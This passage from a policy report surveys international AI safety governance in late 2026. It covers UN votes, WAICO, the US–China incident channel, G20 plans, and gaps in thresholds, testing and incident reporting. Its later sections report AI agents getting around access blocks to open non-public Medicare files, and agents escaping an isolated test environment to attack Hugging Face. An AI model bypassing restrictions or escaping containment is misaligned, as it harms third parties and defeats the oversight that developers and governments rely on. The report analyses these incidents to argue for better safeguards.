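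Russia objected to the Security Council as the venue. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said Western states dominate the Council while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats. He wanted specialised UN groups to handle AI-assisted cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. He thought each state should choose its own forms of human control over AI, and that any wider dialogue should be between states, open to all and based on consensus. His complaint about the seats is fair, although Russia itself holds a permanent one. A consensus rule among 193 states would let any one of them block a decision, so Russia would have a veto outside the Council as well as in it.

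The meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. That is not much of a failure for a briefing. But the United States opposes global rules and Russia opposes using the Council, so a binding resolution on frontier AI looks very unlikely for now. A narrow text on biological weapons might have a better chance because it would extend a duty states have already accepted.

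### Bridgetown

Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at that year's General Assembly, up from five statements four years earlier. Guterres tried to build on this attention at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November.

The organisers expected about 150 participants in person and online, including heads of safety institutes, company leaders, members of the Scientific Panel, and ministers from Norway and Finland, the two countries behind the September call for control of frontier AI. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The agenda left out military AI.

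In Bridgetown, Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI risk-management framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. It would also help every country put these into practice. He wanted it within a year, as Xinhua reported.

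Guterres's list covers most of what a standing forum would work on, so it matters how much of it states would accept. Shared terms and test methods can work in a non-binding framework like the one his envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described. Independent oversight is harder, because developers would have to give the overseer access to their unreleased models, and Guterres did not say who the overseer would be.

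Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor, who may have other priorities, will have only about eleven months to finish what he asked for. The General Assembly has not given the work a mandate, a budget or a negotiator.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity but adopted no negotiated text. The call asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Mottley, participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. They proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips so that countries could share a basic level of computing power.

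The emphasis on capacity is partly a safety measure, though it sets no limits on frontier models. Gill cited World Bank figures that put the number of computer security incident response teams at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network in a country without such a team, the incident might never be reported to an international system. Guterres said at the summit that a UN-supported network for building AI skills has 27 centres in five regions, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). He has proposed a global fund to pay for more of this work.

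Macron made the strongest proposal. In a video message, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris call, and that companies should have to accept its principles to access markets. That would make a voluntary text hard to avoid for any developer that wants customers in those countries. It would need legislation, and Macron did not announce any.

### The vote on Russia's resolution

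In the same week, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes all 193 member states, passed a resolution drafted by Russia by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, China and India voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

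Reports disagree on the number of abstentions. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) gives 42, as do other Russian outlets. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays a UN press release, gives 47, but it also gives 47 for a separate vote on trade, so it may have confused the two. The official UN record should settle the number. The abstentions did not affect the result because the Assembly does not count them when calculating a majority.

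The draft has 13 points and a title about supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It affirms the UN's central role in global discussion of AI, calls for wider access to the technology for developing countries, and warns against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise it. It also calls for human rights to be protected throughout an AI system's life. It does not cover military uses, and no reported provision would set a test or threshold for frontier models.

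Russia and its opponents explained the vote differently. Russia's deputy ambassador Dmitry Chumakov said that Western states objected to sharing technology and wanted to delay important decisions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The opponents mostly objected to the procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions began. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain said that the text lacked consensus. The United States did object to the content, because it thought the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

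States sometimes raise procedural objections to avoid stating others, and some of these states may well dislike the language on monopolies. But their earlier conduct suggests they were not simply voting against the UN. The European countries had supported the Panel in February, and Norway, which voted no, had helped lead the September call for an international institution. The 79 to 57 vote is therefore not a count of the states for and against UN work on AI safety.

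Chumakov also claimed that most delegations did not believe the Western arguments, but by Russia's own figures, 79 delegations supported the draft and 99 voted against it or abstained. In September Russia had told the Security Council that dialogue on AI should rest on consensus, yet two months later it pushed a text on the subject through by majority.

Some less prominent votes had clearer practical reasons. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because the draft secured no money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue. A country that cannot pay for its experts to attend will have little influence on safety standards, regardless of the resolution's wording on inclusion.

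The draft approved by the committee still needs a vote in the General Assembly's plenary, due in December 2026. The plenary usually confirms what its committees approve because the same states sit in both, but the resolution would not be legally binding even if adopted. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and one by China, so agreement on general principles has become harder since then.

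### How close are the Panel and the Dialogue to a standing forum?

| What a standing forum needs | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| A written mandate | Yes, to assess research | Yes, to discuss governance |
| A defined membership of states | No, 40 individual experts | Yes, all UN members, with companies and others taking part |
| A secretariat | Partly, through existing UN staff | Partly, through existing UN staff and voluntary funds |
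| A procedure for decisions | Only for its own reports | None that binds or commits its members |

The Panel is unlikely ever to become a standing forum, and it would probably do its current job worse if it did. People take its findings seriously because its members do not represent governments. If they had to vote on which models a company may release, every state with a frontier developer would want its own people on the Panel.

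The Dialogue is closer, since every government can already attend and the General Assembly could change its mandate with a new resolution. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not block the change alone. But funding it would take more support than Russia's draft received. The UN Charter requires two-thirds of the votes cast for and against on budget decisions, and the draft's 79 to 57 vote was only 58% in favor.

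Even a large majority could not give the Dialogue access to unreleased models, for the same reasons that made Britain's access fragile. Without that access, the Dialogue could still write test methods and collect incident reports, but it would have to rely on developers' own claims about what their newest systems can do.

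## Where do the United States and China stand?

Any body that wants to test unreleased models needs the consent of the governments where developers work, which for most frontier models means the United States and China. The UN's Scientific Panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

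As of early December 2026, the US government discusses AI risk with other states but opposes international bodies that could write rules. China has founded an international organisation for AI, mainly to spread access to the technology. The two countries have agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they have published very little about how the dialogue or the warnings will work.

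### American policy

The Trump administration objects to international institutions more than to talks. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, wrote on X that the United States was committed to diplomacy on AI but rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. He acknowledged some risk in the same remarks, calling AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" and saying that "we have to be careful".

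His administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The older meaning is a system far more capable than any human, so an American document on SI can seem to be about machines that do not exist yet.

The main US federal document on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary previews and the classified threshold in June. The previews last up to 30 days, and the order rules out any compulsory licence or permit. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing and gives the government no task for those 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent of the American testing center, is only consulted.

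A classified threshold cannot serve as an international standard because other governments could not copy it and foreign developers could not know whether their models were above it.

The White House accord of 29 September, in which six American companies accepted outside auditors, takes the same voluntary approach. No other government is a party to it. If one of the companies dismissed its auditor, Canada or Japan could complain but would have no agreement to cite.

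The United States does build international groups to secure supply chains. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, covers chips, AI and rare earths, and it had 24 signatories after a summit in June. At that summit, 34 other countries also signed an American statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. At a Brookings meeting in July, several policy experts asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap. Participants also said that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models, since the government had just held one back. The United States could ask for safety commitments in return for that access, and many states would probably accept them. So far it has used Pax Silica mostly for supply chains and growth.

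### The G20 before Miami

The clearest American position on new bodies came before a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 1 September. An unnamed White House official said that Washington would press the other members not to create new institutions for overseeing AI, according to Stan's *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The G20 has not adopted this request. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

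The request is hard to defeat because the G20 decides by consensus, which lets the United States block a new body by withholding its agreement. Even a text favouring a new body would only be a start, because the G20 cannot compel anyone to act on it.

The G20 leaders' summit has not taken place yet, so it has not produced a declaration. It is due on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a Trump family resort near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

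The American G20 presidency has cut 16 working groups to four tracks and made innovation in AI and advanced manufacturing one of its three pillars, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). Another pillar is deregulation. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026), Patrick reported that two anonymous members of national delegations said the Americans had pressed to remove language on poverty, gender and the energy transition from the draft declaration. Both were plainly annoyed, but their account fits the published agenda.

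Under these conditions, the declaration is very unlikely to support an AI safety body. Whether it includes a sentence opposing such bodies matters more. Other governments could ignore that sentence at home, but Britain, which takes over the presidency next, would have to begin its own negotiations by arguing against a text that every member had just accepted.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

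China's main answer to who should govern AI is WAICO, an organisation that 29 countries agreed in July to establish in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines the agreement article by article.

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop AI that puts people first and is available to everyone
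- to expand cooperation in an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment
- to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't
- to address risks together while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. The organisation is to match supply and demand among its members, help them build skills, and support joint research and open-source software. It is also to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to work with the UN and other organisations.

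WAICO has a Secretariat and a Council, which makes the decisions. The Council meets in plenary every year and elects a chairperson. At least two-thirds of the member states must attend, and they decide by consensus. If they cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. If WAICO had 38 members, for example, at least 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could outvote the other eight. China has no formal veto under these rules, but as the host of a young organisation it is unlikely to need one.

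WAICO gets its money from annual contributions, on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and from paid projects. It can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. A company that makes AI models could therefore pay for work on standards for such models, unless the Council refused. Members can leave with a year's notice.

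Any state may apply to join. The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Serbia and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan also signed, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) reported 38 founding members by November. The original 29 signatories included no G7 country or EU member, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, and nor did the eight that followed in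 July.

WAICO's membership overlaps with that of the American side's groups more than talk of two blocs suggests. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Kenya also belongs to the network of safety institutes. Both countries seem to see advantages in joining groups on both sides, which is sensible for a state without a frontier developer.

WAICO may not legally exist yet. The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said China had been the first to ratify, according to La Verità. Russia's government has accepted the agreement by decree, the Russian site Klerk.ru reported, but the site gives 26 November as the date when both the decree and the agreement itself took effect. The Chinese government, as depositary, keeps the official list of ratifications, which would show whether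 the agreement is in force.

Magliveras warns that if only three states ratified, two of them could meet and take decisions in the name of a world organisation.

### Does WAICO have a mandate for safety standards?

On paper, WAICO has everything a standing forum needs, including a voting rule. It is still unclear whether its mandate covers safeguards for frontier models.

The wording is broad enough to include them. An organisation allowed to align technical standards and address risks together could adopt a test for dangerous cyber capabilities, and members could not easily object that this exceeded its powers. Magliveras thinks it could even produce legally binding principles. When China proposed the body in 2025, foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization'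 Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

None of WAICO's functions in Article 3 mentions frontier models, testing before release, incident reports or inspections. Aligning standards also demands less than setting them, since members could do it by recommending an existing ISO text to one another. WAICO could therefore take up a safety standard for frontier models, but Article 3 does not require it to.

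Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's delegates asked for a department on AI ethics at what it calls WAICO's first summit, in Beijing. They also asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, criticised technological restrictions, and condemned the military use of AI, a subject the WAICO agreement leaves out.

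A week after the signing, experts at the Brookings meeting called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and noted that few African states had joined. The criticism about African membership is now somewhat weaker, because three of the eight states that joined at the end of July are African. The criticism about commitments will hold until the Council adopts something that developers have to follow.

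Even then, China would be the only member with several frontier developers. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. This administration seems very unlikely to accept, given what it asked of the G20.

### The safety system that China describes

Chinese officials often talk about AI governance in terms of fairness. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping called for a "just and equitable" system and warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times interpreted as a rebuke of American policy. In November, Guo Jiakun spoke of a fair and reasonable system. Both phrases are about who has access to the technology and who helps make the rules, not what developers should test.

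WAICO's purposes likewise include no call to slow AI development, and the first is to develop and apply AI. Xi also attacked export restrictions on advanced chips in his July speech, according to La Verità. To Beijing, a proposal to slow down can look much like those restrictions, because a pause would keep the leading country ahead.

Chinese institutions do pay attention to safety. At the ITU's July summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and benchmarks for evaluating foundation models. The network of safety institutes does similar work. Participants at the Brookings meeting said that the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appear in Chinese AI law. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers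 would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of human-level AI.

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. The leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September asked for much the same thing. But this principle is so general that it fits nearly every policy, including the American one.

### The incident channel, step by step

The United States and China held one round of talks on AI risk before Trump returned to office. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and ended without a joint statement. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, and AI has gradually become a minor but separate topic in their talks.

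Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit for the September summit. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

On 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on the visit. It announces a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. It does not define "incident". Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other.

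On 10 November, Bessent described the plan in more detail to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in prepared remarks that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

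On 19 November, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese readout, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent afterwards told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

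| Commitment | Where it stands | Who has stated it |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, 25 September | United States, in writing |
| A channel for incidents | White House fact sheet, 25 September | United States, in writing |
| Exchange of practices for testing models before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November | United States, in a speech, as an expectation |
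| Closer coordination on safety risks, and human control of AI | Readout of the Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | China, in writing, as Xi's view |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview with CNBC | United States, orally |

None of the five is based on a text that both governments signed. The firmest document, the fact sheet, is one government's summary of a conversation. The two governments do not fully agree even on the name. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", but two months later the English version of the Chinese readout still used "artificial intelligence".

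The commitment on military decisions would be the most important if it held, but it is also the hardest to rely on. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. The new commitment is much wider, but the only source for it is an interview. In June Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he supported the leaders' understanding, but that commanders under pressure would come to rely on machine recommendations unless there were clear limits on which decisions must stay with people. Requiring humans to be "involved" sets no such limit, because an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds would meet the requirement.

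American journalists have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That link was a teleprinter line, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 under a signed memorandum specifying the equipment and cable routes. An AI channel needs less hardware, but the two governments still have to decide which office answers at night, which incidents count as serious, how soon a government must call and how much it must reveal about a company's model. As of early December, neither has published an answer to any of these questions.

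The White House has kept the details of its framework for evaluating frontier models even from allies, so it is very unlikely to share them with China. The two countries could still exchange useful testing practices that reveal little about any particular model, such as how many attempts a tester should allow or how to keep an agent contained during a test.

Disputes over trade and technology could also end the arrangement. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and the channel does currently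 depend on the two leaders. They expect to meet again in Miami.

### Britain's plan for 2027

Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. He told reporters in September that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute, made it an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). He said that warnings from people who know the technology had changed his mind, though he did not want to be a "doom-monger". He planned to assure Trump that Britain's approach would be measured.

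The G20 is a good place to try setting up a standing forum for AI safety standards. Its members include the United States, China, the EU and the African Union, as well as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, which have AI developers of their own. The G20 has created a permanent body before. At a summit in London in April 2009, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and has its own secretariat in Basel. The board cannot enforce its recommendations, but its members follow many of them. It has also already raised AI with the G20. In late August 2026, the board's chair told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk driven by AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

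The 2009 summit met during a banking crisis, and the American government wanted the board, whereas Burnham faces an administration that has asked for the opposite. His claim to expertise also looked weaker within days, when the White House's part in the access dispute became public. Settling the dispute may have taught British negotiators something, but it also showed that they had the weaker position.

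Burnham has not yet said whether his plan is for a declaration, a common test or a new institution. The British summit is due in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, and an official's list of possible priorities covers public debt, reform of the financial system, private investment and development banks, according to myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*, which relays Reuters. The list does not include AI, but this may mean little, because the story was about the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and the official may only have been asked about finance.

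### What two powers could settle without the rest

The United States and China are the only pair of governments that could together make most of the world's frontier models pass the same tests. Each would need to require the tests only of its own developers, and no other country would have to agree.

The United States and China could also settle some matters that mainly concern the two of them. Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory during a test and entered the network of a Chinese power company. It would look like an American attack to the engineers in China. A call from Washington within the hour might prevent retaliation. This is the best argument for the channel, and it holds even if the two governments agree on nothing else.

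The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, however, did not obviously threaten China's national security, so the channel would probably have gone unused both times. Even if it had been used, Australia would have learned nothing, because it is not connected to the channel. A third country that wants a warning needs either its own agreement with Washington or a system open to everyone.

The United States and China also cannot bind developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada or Sakana AI in Japan. These companies may be behind the leaders today, but a model that is a year behind could still be dangerous. Open-weight models are even harder to control. Chinese developers publish many of them, and participants at the Brookings meeting thought that these releases had done more for poorer countries than Chinese diplomacy had. Beijing and Washington could agree on when a developer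 may publish a model's weights, but once the weights are out, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Police and regulators in other countries will then have to deal with the result.

It is also unclear whether other governments would accept a threshold chosen by the United States and China. The EU already has its own rules and Australia is preparing some. Both would want to see the evidence before relying on the threshold, and some of that evidence is classified. Such an agreement would be particularly difficult for China, which has told the 37 other founding members of WAICO that AI should be governed by all. At the Shanghai conference, António Guterres said that the technology "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", a position the Chinese hosts could not easily dispute in public.

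Participants at the Brookings meeting in July doubted that the UN General Assembly would produce anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident.

Nuclear diplomacy is a precedent for combining the two. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to a disarmament committee in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons then obtained changes, including stronger promises on peaceful nuclear energy and on disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The superpowers could write the first draft alone because they had already agreed on what they wanted to prevent, whereas the United States and China have not yet agreed on what counts as an AI incident.

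## Which safeguards are still not coordinated across borders?

Governments have made the most progress in pooling scientific evidence on frontier AI. They have not agreed on capability thresholds, and they do not accept one another's test results. A developer whose AI agent breaks into a foreign government's systems can still largely decide when to report the breach.

### Ten venues and six functions

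The table compares ten venues on the six functions an international body could perform. The marks are judgments about what each venue was doing in early December 2026, so promises and unused powers do not count.

| Venue | Evidence | Standards | Testing | Incident reports | Verification | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits and Paris call | Done: International AI Safety Report | Partly: companies choose thresholds | Absent: framework only promised | Absent: only promised | Absent: no follow-up | Absent: rare meetings |
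| Network of safety institutes | Partly: findings on method | Partly: advice, no thresholds | Partly: joint exercises, no right of access | Absent: no mandate | Absent: no power over developers | Absent: no known procedure |
| G7 and OECD | Partly: companies' own answers | Partly: voluntary code | Absent: left to developers | Partly: count of press reports | Absent: no audit | Absent: no AI procedure |
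| Council of Europe convention | Absent: not its task | Partly: duties on rights, no tests | Absent: no testers | Absent: no channel | Absent: reviews not begun | Absent: no procedure |
| ISO, IEC and ITU | Partly: technical reports | Partly: methods, no danger levels | Absent: they only write methods | Absent: not their task | Partly: certifiers check procedures | Absent: too slow |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Done: report and briefs | Absent: no negotiation | Absent: existing research only | Absent: past cases only | Absent: no mandate | Absent: yearly meeting |
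| UN Security Council | Partly: briefings | Absent: power unused | Absent: no testers | Absent: no channel | Absent: no inspectors | Partly: can meet quickly, no AI procedure |
| WAICO | Absent: research only planned | Absent: none adopted | Absent: not in mandate | Absent: not in mandate | Absent: no inspectors | Absent: no procedure |
| US–China dialogue | Partly: exchange of views | Absent: none agreed | Absent: exchange of practices only expected | Absent: channel only announced | Absent: none agreed | Absent: channel only announced |
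| European Union | Partly: among members | Partly: legal duties, no common limit | Partly: one agency tests some models | Partly: duty covers the EU only | Partly: regulator can demand documents | Partly: network for cyber crises |

Only the summits and the UN have fully performed any of the six functions. Both have done so only for the pooling of evidence.

The table therefore supports the claim that no standing forum exists. The EU fills the most columns, but its 27 members cannot decide for the countries that produce most frontier models. The Security Council could bind those countries, but it has no agreed rules to impose. The EU's example suggests that a standing forum is possible among states that already share a legal system.

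Together, the ten venues still do not amount to a forum, because each covers different countries and companies. An American developer might answer the OECD's questionnaire, follow the EU's code of practice and give the British institute access to a model, while a Chinese developer competing for the same customers in Africa might do none of these.

### Thresholds without a common scale

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the thresholds that leading developers use. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" risk, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Each scale applies only to the company's own models. If OpenAI told a foreign government that a model was "Critical", officials would not know what level Anthropic would give the same model.

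Separate thresholds can also weaken each other. According to Mengesha, Anthropic has proposed that a developer could lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without them. This makes commercial sense, since a careful company gains little by holding back a capability that anyone can buy elsewhere, but it would also let the least careful developer loosen the rules for the others.

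Some experimental evidence suggests that uncertainty about thresholds makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg on climate tipping points, in which a group loses heavily if its members contribute too little to a common fund. When players did not know how large the fund had to be, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, which can bargain for years and punish each other afterwards. Governments that agreed on a threshold for AI would still not know where the danger begins, but each would know when the others had promised to act.

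### Test results that stop at the border

Even with a shared threshold, developers could face a separate test in every country. Governments have solved this problem for some other products. EU and US drug regulators, for example, rely on each other's inspections of most medicine factories because each side has assessed the other's inspectors. No comparable agreement exists for frontier models.

To accept a foreign test result, a government would need to know which test the evaluator ran and see enough of the evidence to trust it. The United States keeps its framework for evaluating frontier models secret even from allies, so British officials could not have used an American result in place of their own test of Mythos 5.1. If the two governments had recognized each other's test results, the dispute over access would have mattered less.

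Under mutual recognition, if Britain promised to accept any partner's certificate, a developer could take its model to the most lenient partner. Faveri and colleagues want more consistent rules partly to stop companies from shopping around for the most convenient regulator. Governments would therefore need to agree on a minimum test before recognising each other's results, and would need a way to suspend a partner whose testers did poor work.

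### Containment during tests

A containment rule would specify how a developer must isolate a system during a test and when it must stop the test. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents would have needed different rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The Medicare agent was searching online for information about public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. It got around repeated blocks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

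None of the ten venues has adopted a rule that requires every test to run offline, or one that halts any agent that tries to bypass an access restriction until a person has checked what it did. The offline rule would have prevented the Medicare breach, but it would also stop developers from learning how agents behave on the real internet before customers use them. The second rule might be better because it would let agents go online during tests.

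Such a rule would also depend on monitoring. OpenAI found the breach only in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had promised to monitor training more closely and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). Other developers are not required to do as much.

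### Systems that stay inside the company

The agent in the Medicare case was internal and lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered it. The American previews and most proposals for government testing work this way, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models largely start when a company puts a model on the market.

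Cross-border coordination of safeguards leaves out the period when a new model may be most dangerous to outsiders. During this period, the developer's staff may use the model for months with its filters switched off, and foreign governments may not know it exists.

California has gone further than most by requiring large developers to give its emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The summaries could help California prepare, but the law does not require the state to share them with other countries. An international rule could require developers to tell their national safety institute when they begin using a model above an agreed threshold, and could specify when the institute must warn its counterparts abroad.

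### The Medicare breach as a timeline

The Medicare case shows what happens without a common rule on incident reporting. The agent entered the portal on 18 June American time, early on 19 June in Australia. Most details of what followed come from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 18 June |
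|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files on the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 89 |
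| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | Australians learn of the breach from Anthony Albanese, who is in New York | 98 |

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

### Did any rule require earlier notice?

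There is apparently no shared rule on when AI companies must notify authorities of a breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged to the inquiry that the decision to notify authorities had been up to them. Kwon said that when OpenAI learned of the breaches, "we were trying to come up with a standard to apply". The United States also has no general system that requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour.

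None of the existing laws that look relevant clearly fits. The 72-hour reporting duty in Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 applies to organisations that pay a ransom, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026). Data breach laws usually require the attacked organisation to report, but Services Australia could not report a breach it had not noticed. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

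California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but not an agent that reads files on a statistics server. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which it defines by outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports under both laws go to the jurisdiction's own authorities, so neither law would have required developers to tell Australia, even if the incident had been covered.

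In its code of conduct, the G7 asks developers to share information about incidents but sets no deadline. OpenAI published a reporting framework on 16 September, six days after the email. In it, the company promises to publish reports within six business days if they are ready and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Tom's Hardware notes that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication makes sense, since a public report could lead attackers to a weakness before the owner has fixed it, but that does not justify waiting to tell the owner.

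Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law in the breach. But the Australian Federal Police had not investigated, because nobody had formally reported a crime, so neither the police nor a court has settled whether the breach was illegal.

### What a common rule would have changed

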